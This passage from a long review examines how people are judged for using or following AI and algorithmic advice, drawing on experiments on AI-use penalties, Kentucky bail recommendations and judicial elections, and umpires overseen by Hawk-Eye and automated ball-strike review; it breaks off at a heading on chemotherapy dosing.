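In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied how people who use AI expect to be judged and how others actually judge them. Dolan (2025) describes their four online experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or a conventional dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to say how they had done the work.

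In another experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other employees. The fear of being judged for using AI therefore had some basis, although people may misjudge how harshly others will judge them.

A hiring experiment produced a more mixed result. In it, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, and their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. The penalty for using AI also depended on the task. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, it disappeared for a digital task that suited AI,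 such as writing personalised emails, and the AI users seemed slightly better suited to the task.

Clinicians show the same pattern of disapproval. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians from the Johns Hopkins health system read about a physician who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. In different versions, the physician used no generative AI, used it to verify a decision, or used it as the main tool for deciding. The clinicians then rated the physician on scales from 1 to 7.

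| The physician's use of AI | Clinical skills | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The same clinicians rated generative AI as slightly useful for accurate assessments (4.30, where 4 is the midpoint), yet they rated a colleague lower for using it. Presenting the AI as a check recovered a little over half of the lost rating for clinical skills. This could encourage a physician to form her own view before consulting the AI, which would protect her from some automation bias, or it could just encourage her to describe her use that way.

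Yang and colleagues surveyed clinicians who volunteered from one health system in August and September 2024, and opinions may have changed since. The clinicians knew very little about the imaginary physician. Reif told Dolan that the penalties in her experiments might be weaker if evaluators knew the person. That seems plausible, but the evaluators on Upwork knew exactly how accurate each worker had been and still marked them down for using AI, so information about results doesn't necessarily remove the penalty.

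The penalty also appears in judgements of finished work and in pay. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, found that engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI. Across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, found that people paid workers less for using AI, including gig workers who received real money. Perceived effort explained part of the reduction, as did doubts about whether the main ideas were really the worker's.

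Patients can react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The penalty was stronger among younger people, so general familiarity with technology may not be enough to weaken it.

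Most of this evidence concerns being seen to use AI at all, rather than being seen to follow its advice. If a radiologist's hospital gives everyone in her department the same software, her colleagues can't think less of her for having it, but they can judge her on how often she agrees with it. The evaluators on Upwork made that kind of judgement, so their scores are the closest evidence on reliance, even though they were judging strangers' work on blurred images.

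### Advice that is often wrong

The AI in both of Almog's experiments performed much better than the participants, so almost any extra scepticism was bound to make their decisions worse. Where AI advice is often wrong, the fear of being seen to follow it could improve decisions even if people's judgement stayed the same.

Whether image concern helps depends on who is more often right when the person and the AI disagree. For example, suppose that they disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 30 of them, the person in 50 and neither in 20. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 64 randomly chosen cases, she averages 37.2 correct answers. If being seen makes her switch in only 56 random cases, she averages 38.8. If the AI is right in 50 cases and the person in 30, the same change leaves her with 1.6 fewer correct answers on average.

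Being seen to follow AI advice might also change people's behaviour less when they already know the advice is poor. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, summarised by Harvard, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. Some had an AI that was about 85% accurate and others had one that was about 75% accurate, and they knew which they had. Those with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one because they were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Dell'Acqua did not vary whether anyone could see how often the recruiters followed the AI. But recruiters who are already alert to errors follow fewer wrong recommendations, so an audience that makes them warier could mostly lead them to reject correct ones.

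A brief job on Upwork also can't show how people behave among colleagues they have worked with for years. Almog thinks his experiments understate how much workers care about their image, because real evaluators use vaguer criteria and real jobs include many tasks, so workers have more reason to appear capable in general. But colleagues who have watched a radiologist read scans for ten years have better evidence of her skill than how often she agrees with the software. Being seen to follow the software could matter less to her than to a freelancer whom the evaluator knows only by two percentages.

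### Workplaces that expect people to use AI

The results of the hiring experiment suggest that an audience of regular AI users might reverse the penalty. A worker who answers to such an audience might follow more advice to avoid looking stubborn or out of date. But an employee who pleases her manager by using AI could still lose some goodwill from her coworkers. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, a 2026 study, found that people were less willing to help colleagues who worked with AI.

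Almog cites a more encouraging study by Grimon and Mills of child protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm in team meetings, and they received training on what information they had that the algorithm lacked. The workers made better decisions with the algorithm. Almog suggests that introducing it this way may have reduced the stigma of using it, but the training could also have helped by teaching the workers when to disagree with it.

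Pressure to use AI can also lower accuracy. In Almog's model of the image task, accuracy is highest when the audience doesn't care how often a worker follows the AI, and falls if the audience punishes or rewards her for it. For example, an employer might count how often staff adopt the AI's answers, making each adoption worth a tenth as much to a worker as a correct answer. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she would switch to its answer whenever she was less than 95% sure of her own. A worker who was 90% sure would therefore switch to an answer that was less likely to be right.

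## Court records: bail judges, recommendations and elections

A bail judge has more at stake than the Upwork freelancers, who risked one small job. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the news may report her decision, and in many American states she also has to win the next election. Courts record judges' decisions and often an algorithm's recommendations, so researchers can study how people with a real audience have treated thousands of recommendations. But researchers can't assign audiences at random, so the judges' motives are harder to establish.

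After an arrest, a judge decides the conditions for releasing the defendant before trial. The judge can require money bail, and a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Bail is legally meant to ensure that defendants return to court and don't endanger the public, so the judge has to predict what each defendant will do.

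An algorithm can give a judge a prediction, a recommendation or both. A prediction describes how risky a defendant is compared with others. A recommendation also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the same predictions can support very different recommendations. In Kentucky, defendants could score from 0 to 24 points for risk. The state legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had previously granted such release in only 32% of cases, and a cutoff of 4 points would have matched their existing practice.

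### Kentucky's new recommendations

Kentucky's score came from a checklist of twelve questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and earlier misdemeanour convictions added two. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within a day of the arrest, a court officer described the case to a judge over the phone and could mention the risk level but not the exact score. The judge decided within a few minutes.

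On June 8, 2011, a new law added the recommendation for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of recommendations from that of predictions. The scoring method stayed the same, and judges could already ask for the risk level. If recommendations mattered only because of the information they gave about risk, the law should have had little effect. Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest.

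Lenient decisions, meaning release without money bail, rose by 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

A second comparison covered only defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is nearly as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. Under the new law, falling just below the cut-off raised the chance of a lenient decision by 12.7 percentage points. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because defendants with 13 points were labelled "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges were lenient with 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this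 is a rise of roughly 40%.

The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Part of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing the label for the first time. To find out how many had ignored it, Albright turned to the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The "low" label raised lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that judges had used the labels in about 80% of cases. The effect of the recommendation, in percentage points, is then

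R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

where L is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high". The old gap of 6.5 points included 80% of L, so L can be at most 6.5 / 0.80, or 8.1. That puts R between 4.6 and 6.2 points, and the rise in lenient decisions for these marginal cases between about 30% and 40%.

This range leaves out the statistical uncertainty, which is large because the data cover less than three months before the law. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could easily be due to chance. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, L could be as high as 13 and the recommendation might have had no effect near the cut-off. However, Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

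Albright's earlier versions of the paper gave higher estimates of the increase for marginal cases, 50% in March 2024 and 40% in November 2024. In both, Albright attributed the result to the "reputational cover" that recommendations give judges, while the 2025 version refers to reducing their liability. The meaning is much the same, since the only harm to judges in the 2025 model is damage to their reputation, not lawsuits.

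Judges clearly relied on the recommendations, but whether their decisions improved is less clear, because Albright's estimates cover what judges decided and not how defendants behaved afterwards. The recommendations may also have had little effect on how many people were jailed. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Many defendants given money bail pay it, so a large fall in its use would not necessarily free many people.

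### Cover and its rivals

In Albright's model, a recommendation to release lets a judge share the blame with the legislature if the defendant then misbehaves. Suppose a release that goes badly lowers her reputation by 10 points, detaining someone carries a penalty of 1 point, and half of the people she gives money bail end up detained. She then sets money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 0.5 / 10, or 5%. If the legislature takes half of the blame, the threshold rises to 10% and she releases more people.

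In the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, the judge is penalized for departing from a recommendation, so cover, meaning protection from blame, mainly strengthens cautious advice. Kentucky's advice was bold, and judges still followed it more. If cover is the reason, it can also work by reducing the penalty for a mistake the judge fears, so bold advice can provide it too.

The results fit cover much better than the idea that recommendations only convey information. But at least three other explanations fit them as well:

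- Lenient bail became the default. It was now the only option that needed no stated reason, which could matter in a phone call of a few minutes.
- Judges obeyed a new policy. Some may think they should follow the legislature's wishes whether or not anyone would blame them.
- The law changed judges' idea of what was normal. A judge who had worried that her colleagues would find her soft could take it as a sign that leniency was acceptable.

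Each of these explanations predicts more leniency for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones. The results for the least risky defendants are slight evidence against cover. These defendants were unlikely to cause a scandal, so the judge had little blame to share, but leniency rose by about as many percentage points for them as for anyone else. A default or a policy for everyone scoring below 14 points explains this more naturally. Cover could still explain it if judges feared even a tiny chance of a scandal, which is possible because they had been demanding money from a third of these defendants.

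The Kentucky study can't separate the explanations, because it doesn't vary the audience and because the recommendation, the requirement to give a reason and the legislature's approval all arrived together. If judges had to give a reason for either choice, the default effect should mostly disappear. If recommendations matter because they protect judges from blame, they should have the strongest effect on judges who face a hostile press or a close election.

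Albright also cites remarks that suggest people do think about blame. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee killed someone, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the low bail didn't fit the risk assessment. A school therapist asked, about a student flagged by an algorithm, "you're just going to let them go?" In New York City, judges often said in court that the law had forced them to release people. This last example is weaker because judges who have no choice aren't using a recommendation as cover, and the state's 2020 reform did make release mandatory for nearly all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, as an article in Inquest explains.

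The effect may also work in reverse. Albright describes a 2024 study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose officers decide whether to detain immigrants. After the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release, the release rate fell by 50%, perhaps because officers had lost their cover for releasing people. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't all be attributed to the missing recommendations. Immigration officers also answer to superiors, and may simply have understood that the agency now wanted more detention.

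### Judges before an election

Elections come closer to testing whether accountability affects reliance on algorithms, because they change how much the public scrutinises a judge while the algorithm stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who faced a competitive partisan election in 2017 with colleagues who didn't. The sample covers 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019 and includes 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election.

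| | Judges up for re-election | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 9,513 | 29,440 |
| Released after a recommendation to detain | 68% | 67% |
| Released after a recommendation to release | 89% | 88% |
| Recommendations overridden | 23% | 23% |

Over the whole period, the two groups were almost identical. But just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial barely changed. The online appendix by Angelova and colleagues plots the effects by quarter but doesn't list their sizes. The judges up for re-election heard about 865 cases per quarter, and the algorithm recommended detention in about 170 of them. With so few of these cases, the release rate can move by seven points by chance, so only a fairly large drop would stand out.

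Judges who agreed more often with recommendations to detain may have been relying more on the algorithm, or they may have become harsher and detained more people regardless of its recommendations. Elections can make judges harsher even without an algorithm. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed studies and found that re-election campaigns make judges more punitive, whether or not the elections are partisan or contested. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Dippel and Poyker found the clearest sentencing cycles in states with competitive judicial elections and many campaign donors, including Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Washington.

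Recommendations to release should help show whether judges rely more on the algorithm or have simply become harsher. Judges who rely on it more should follow these recommendations more often, while judges who have become harsher should override more of them. The main finding by Angelova and colleagues concerns only recommendations to detain, and for recommendations to release the appendix gives only a graph. Even finding no change in how often judges follow recommendations to release wouldn't settle the question, because judges who want to look tough will probably start with the defendants who seem most dangerous, and those are mostly the ones the algorithm recommends detaining.

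A better test would compare defendants just above and just below the cut-off for detention. If judges had only become harsher, release rates should fall by about the same amount on both sides before an election. If the recommendation had gained influence, the gap in release rates between the two sides should widen. Unless someone shows that it does, the election result is evidence that judges treat people marked as high-risk more severely, but only possible evidence that they rely more on the recommendation.

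Extra effort is an unlikely explanation because the judges quickly returned to normal after the vote. If they had studied their cases more closely and learned something about the algorithm, they would probably have kept some of that knowledge. They also knew what voters feared, and accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people don't know their audience's views.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that scrutiny of this kind won't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct result only weakly supports this conclusion, because even well-chosen detentions would barely have changed the misconduct rate. If releases after a recommendation to detain fell by ten points, judges would detain two more people in every hundred, since these recommendations make up 20% of cases. If 30% of those additional detainees would otherwise have missed court or been rearrested, misconduct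 would fall by only 0.6 cases per hundred defendants, too little to detect with 865 cases a quarter. The small change does mean that jailing more people made the public little safer.

### Whether more following would help

If judges override algorithms badly, a judge who follows more recommendations out of nervousness could make better decisions by accident. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the quality of overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there see two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for rearrest. A 6 for rearrest leads to a recommendation to detain. The 62 judges in the study overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. The advice still affected their decisions, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from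 release to detain.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because simply comparing misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if she had released the 85% with the lowest scores.

This requires knowing how people would have behaved if they hadn't been in jail. The court assigned cases roughly at random among the judges on a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly all defendants with low scores. By extending the trend from strict judges to lenient ones, the researchers could estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone had been released.

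About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had picked people at random, though that figure is much less certain.

| Who goes free | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
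| People the judges chose | 83% | 15.9% |
| People the algorithm recommended releasing | just over 80% | 13.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

Releasing everyone would apparently have produced a lower misconduct rate than the judges achieved. That can only be true if the people they jailed were less likely to misbehave than the people they released. The figures in the table imply that about 9% of those jailed would have misbehaved if released, though the true rate could be as high as 20%.

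Judges may care about things other than the average misconduct rate, such as preventing violent crimes. But the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent rearrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

Following every recommendation would probably have reduced misconduct in this city without jailing many more people, because the judges already released about as many defendants as the algorithm recommended. Election pressure is a poor way to get judges to follow the recommendations. In every hundred cases, these judges jailed about ten people the algorithm would have released and released about nine it would have jailed. If fear of voters only stopped judges from releasing people the algorithm would have jailed, they would jail about 26 people in every hundred instead of 17. This would prevent some crimes, but the ten needless or doubtful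 detentions would remain.

Pressure to follow the algorithm would also fall on the 10% of judges who did better than it. They overrode it about as often as the others, so counting overrides wouldn't identify them. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct, as the review *Man and machine* (2026) notes. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, gender and party made no detectable difference.

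One result suggests that fear can make judges reject good advice. According to the NBER summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), some judges became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant who had been released before trial and then arrested for a serious violent crime. In the following work periods, the weaker judges' release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate didn't change. The weaker judges mainly jailed more low-risk defendants, whom the algorithm would have released, and misconduct did not detectably fall.

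Angelova and colleagues see this as overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that a similar finding, that judges became harsher, would also fit fear of blame, because such a case can draw attention to lenient judges. If so, the fear made judges rely less on recommendations to release and probably made their decisions worse. Just before an election, the same fear could make judges agree more often with recommendations to detain.

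### Judges who ignore scores or use them selectively

A recommendation gives a judge little protection from blame if nobody would notice whether the judge followed it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. Most of the judges ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". In its own analysis, the state sentencing commission found no effect on sentences.

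For defendants with a low or high risk of reconviction, the tool displayed the words "Additional Information", which suggested that the judge order a background report. It didn't recommend a sentence, and a judge who followed it couldn't later cite it as the reason for a lenient one. The commission had removed an earlier, more detailed display after public criticism. Pruss attributes the tool's failure to these changes, to different local habits about ordering reports and to poor communication with judges, more than to distrust of algorithms. Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part, and they probably knew more about such tools than most, so the others may have paid even less attention to it.

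Some professionals resist algorithms because the tools make them more accountable. Pruss describes field studies by Brayne, who observed police in Los Angeles, and Christin, who observed judges and prosecutors. In both studies, people worried that the technology could monitor their work and limit their discretion. Some dragged their feet or made the system's data useless. Accountability lowered reliance here, with no sign that anyone had become better at spotting wrong advice.

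Other judges follow scores for some defendants but not others. In Kentucky, according to Pruss, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened racial gaps in release. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, but they also departed from the scores in ways that spared some young people longer sentences.

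Judges may also use scores to justify decisions they have already made. *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* (Feiner, 2024) reports on Northwestern University research about this habit. If a judge cites the score when it supports her and explains it away when it doesn't, she protects herself from blame without relying on the algorithm at all, yet court records would still show her following its advice when the two agree.

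Judges in Kentucky can't all have used the recommendations only to justify their usual decisions, because they would then have kept setting money bail as often as before. Some may have wanted to release more people for years but feared bad headlines. These judges would also have used the recommendations to justify what they already wanted, and doing so would have changed their decisions.

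## Sports records: officials whose calls a machine can publicly reverse

Tennis and baseball umpires make a call, and if a player objects, a camera system checks it and can reverse it in front of the crowd. Because umpires get no advice from the machine before they decide, their records don't measure reliance on advice directly. But unlike court records, they include the right answer for almost every decision, even those nobody questioned. Researchers can use them to see whether people who expect public correction become more accurate or just make different mistakes.

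### Line calls in tennis

In March 2006, a tournament in Florida became the first on the men's tennis tour to let players challenge line calls with Hawk-Eye. Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to estimate where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. Players get two or three challenges per set and keep a challenge if it succeeds. A large screen shows the result to the umpires, players and crowd at the same time.

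In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied how tennis umpires responded when Hawk-Eye could overturn their calls. Their revised analysis, from November 2026, covers 698 men's singles matches played from 2005 to 2008. Players could challenge calls in 589 matches, while in the other 109 Hawk-Eye only recorded the ball. The researchers reconstructed the umpires' original calls from the ball's path, the winner of each point and the records of challenges. Up to ten officials work on a match and the chair umpire can overrule the others, so the results describe whole crews rather than individual umpires.

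Without challenges, crews got 0.6% of all calls wrong, but 33% of those within 20 mm of the line. Once players could challenge, crews became more likely to call a close ball in. Within 20 mm of the line, the share of out balls mistakenly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, and the share of in balls mistakenly called out fell by 4.1 points. Chance could easily explain the 4.1-point fall, but the fall was clearer, at 7.7 points, for balls that landed 20 to 40 mm inside the line.

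Overall accuracy did not measurably worsen. The table shows mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, before any statistical adjustment.

| | No challenges | With challenges, first call | With challenges, after reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Final decisions improved, and reversals account for about 70% of the improvement. The rest comes from better first calls, but after adjustment that part is small enough to be due to chance. Crews had been making more mistaken "out" calls than mistaken "in" calls, and they became more willing to call balls in, which made the two mistakes about equally common. This change seems to have hurt calls on serves within 20 mm of the line, where the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

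### Why umpires might prefer to call a ball in

If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball the umpire called in was out, the challenger wins the point. If it shows that a ball the umpire called out was in, the rally cannot resume because the call has already stopped play. The umpire then has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either replays the point or awards it to the challenger. Players have sometimes reacted furiously to these judgements, so an umpire who wants to avoid such reactions has a reason to call doubtful balls in.

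Umpires who simply wanted fewer reversals, however, should have called more balls out, because challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Suppose an umpire thinks a ball is equally likely to be in or out, knows these rates and cares only about reversals. She should call it in only if she finds a reversed "out" call at least 0.338 / 0.216, or about 1.6, times as unpleasant as a reversed "in" call.

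In the January 2024 version, Almog and colleagues attributed the shift to the psychological burden of being overruled by AI. They used a model of attention to estimate that umpires cared twice as much about mistaken "out" calls once players could challenge them. In the November 2026 version, they put less weight on this explanation and concluded only that the shift is consistent with officials avoiding contentious reversals.

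The more cautious conclusion seems right, because umpires could behave this way even if being corrected didn't embarrass them. An umpire who only wants the right player to win the point should also prefer to call doubtful balls in, because Hawk-Eye can fully repair a mistaken "in" call but can't always repair a mistaken "out" call. To separate the two motives, a tournament could keep the same rules for replaying points but not reveal to the crowd or the players which umpire had made the mistake. If umpires still leaned towards "in", embarrassment would not be needed to explain it.

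Crews also reacted to individual reversals during a match. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they called later close balls "in" 11.5 points more often than after it upheld one. After it reversed an "in" call, they called them "in" 6.7 points less often, though this result is less certain. They seem to have been avoiding the kind of mistake the crowd had just seen.

The evidence for the general shift is fairly good but not conclusive. Only seven tournaments in the sample had no challenges, and there is no proper control group, because umpires at clay-court tournaments, which didn't use Hawk-Eye challenges, could already check the ball's mark. Almog and colleagues measure the shift as the rise in mistakes just outside the line minus the average change just inside it, which comes to 14.5 points. When they compared only events observed both with and without challenges, the shift fell to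 10.2 points, and a shift of that size could be due to chance. The shift kept the same direction whichever event they left out.

### Balls and strikes in baseball

When a batter doesn't swing, the home-plate umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. The strike zone is an imaginary box above home plate. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball began to let the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls. The Automated Ball-Strike System then shows where the pitch went and gives the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever a challenge fails.

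*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026 and 8,447 challenges from 2026. Of these challenges, 53.6% succeeded. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) gives nearly the same figure for the full season. Players challenged only about 5% of the calls they could have, so umpires are wrong far less than half the time.

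Players also leave many wrong calls unchallenged. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first-inning strikeout of Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals, with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the last pitch outside the strike zone. Marte's team had both challenges left, but he didn't use one. Anyone could find the umpire's mistake in the data, but the stadium screen never showed a reversal.

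To find out whether umpires had become more precise or had only moved their idea of the zone, Lee and colleagues modelled the chance of a strike call near each edge. Leaving out their adjustments for other factors, the model is

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

where *d* is how many inches inside a fixed reference edge the pitch passed, with negative values for pitches outside it. Umpires call half of pitches strikes at a point α inches outside that edge, and σ describes how gradually their calls change around that point. If σ is 1, for example, the chance of a strike rises from 27% one inch outside the point to 73% one inch inside it. Lowering α shrinks the called zone, which means fewer mistaken strikes but more mistaken balls. Lowering σ makes umpires more precise and should generally reduce both.

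In 2026, α fell below the level predicted from the previous eleven seasons at every edge except the top. The zone umpires called had moved towards the machine's. Their precision had been improving before 2026 and stayed close to that trend. The table shows the results for three types of pitch near the zone's edges, with mistakes in every season measured against the 2026 zone.

| Pitch | Outside pitches called strikes, 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside pitches called balls, 2015–25 | 2026 |
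|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Mistaken strike calls fell sharply, while mistaken ball calls clearly rose only for changeups. Umpires' gradual gain in precision may explain why calling a smaller zone added so few mistaken balls. Greater precision would normally have reduced mistaken balls too, but the smaller zone probably offset that reduction.

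### A new zone in the same year

Umpires may have changed their calls because the official definition of a strike changed, rather than because they feared reversals. The traditional rulebook zone is a three-dimensional space whose height depends on the batter's stance. The machine uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) stresses that this is not the rulebook zone. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* says the site, which rates umpires' accuracy, uses the machine's zone for 2026 but its old method for earlier seasons.

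Some of the earlier "mistakes" in the table were therefore calls that umpires had no reason to think wrong at the time. Lee and colleagues adjust their estimates of α for the change in definition, but they accept that either the new zone or the challenge system could have caused the shift, because every umpire got both at the same time.

A cleaner test could compare teams that have run out of challenges with teams that still have some. The strike zone is the same for both, but teams without challenges can no longer expose the umpire's mistakes. If fear of reversal matters, umpires should call close pitches differently for the two groups.

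The two sides also put unequal pressure on umpires. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, fielding sides challenged about 31% to 65% of the balls that should have been strikes, depending on the distance, while batting sides challenged only 19% to 30% of the strikes that should have been balls. Catchers were also better at choosing what to challenge. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* shows that, in part of the 2026 season, catchers won 59.4% of their 2,296 challenges and batters won 47.4% of their 2,064.

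Pitches wrongly called balls were therefore more likely to lead to a public reversal, so an umpire who wanted to avoid reversals should have called more strikes. But umpires called a smaller strike zone than before. This doesn't show that they ignored the risk of reversal, because the new definition of the zone could have hidden a tendency to call more strikes. Still, officials in both sports did not, on the whole, shift their calls away from the mistake that players were more likely to expose.

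### What umpires do after a reversal

The findings on individual reversals are less affected by the new definition because Lee and colleagues compared calls within the same game. After the machine changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game than umpires whose calls it had upheld. After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but this could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues found no consistent change in precision.

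Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although a small one could have remained. The umpires seem to have adjusted their calls for a few innings without learning anything lasting about the strike zone. They also got feedback on very few calls, and only on those that a player thought were wrong.

Scrutiny may have reduced favouritism. Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections generally benefited from a smaller strike zone than other batters. The gap narrowed considerably in 2026. This could be another effect of the clearer definition, but an older study also linked scrutiny to less favouritism. According to the University of Texas at Austin (2007), Hamermesh and colleagues found that umpires favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, and did so less at well-attended games and in ballparks that monitored calls electronically. Baseball Prospectus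 cautions that the monitoring result depends on the bias having been real.

Umpires may also concentrate harder when more people care about a call. Archsmith, a researcher quoted by the University of Maryland, reports that calls are much more accurate when the stakes are high, and suggests that umpires dislike public attention. If they already made this effort before 2026, the challenge system had less room to improve their precision.

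### Costly reversals in other jobs

People who expect public correction have a reason to trade one kind of mistake for another when the consequences differ. Both the chance that each mistake will be exposed and what happens to them if it is matter. In tennis, the consequences of having an "out" call reversed seem to have outweighed the lower probability of a reversal.

In many other jobs, the mistake that is easier to expose also brings more blame, as when a bail judge releases someone who then commits a crime. Suppose a hospital uses software to recheck every scan that a radiologist clears but none that she sends for more tests, and then shows her department the cancers she missed. She would probably send more women for tests. If software also advised her before she decided, she might become more willing to follow advice to order tests and less willing to follow advice to clear a scan, even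 if she had become no better at judging either kind of advice.

Whether patients benefit depends on where she started and how serious each mistake is. In the tennis data, for example, the change in umpires' first calls removed about 1.6 mistaken "out" calls per 100 close balls and added about 0.4 mistaken "in" calls, once reversals are taken into account. That change is worthwhile only if a mistaken "in" call does less than four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call.

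A hospital's software would also be less reliable than Hawk-Eye. Almog and colleagues point out that workers may fear a less accurate system's corrections less, because they can reasonably dispute them or blame the system for the reversal. But a radiologist who expects her department to favor the software's answer could start giving the answer she expects from the software. In baseball, moving towards the machine's zone makes an umpire's calls more accurate by definition, but a radiologist who moves towards the software's answer may disregard information about the patient that the software doesn't have.

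## Surveys and mock cases: whom people blame when advice is followed or ignored

The Kentucky judges in Albright's study behaved as if following a recommendation protected them from blame, but court records can't show whether the public would have blamed them less. Researchers can test this more directly by describing a decision that went wrong, varying whether the decision-maker had followed the advice, and asking people how much they blame the decision-maker.

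### A harmful dose of chemotherapy

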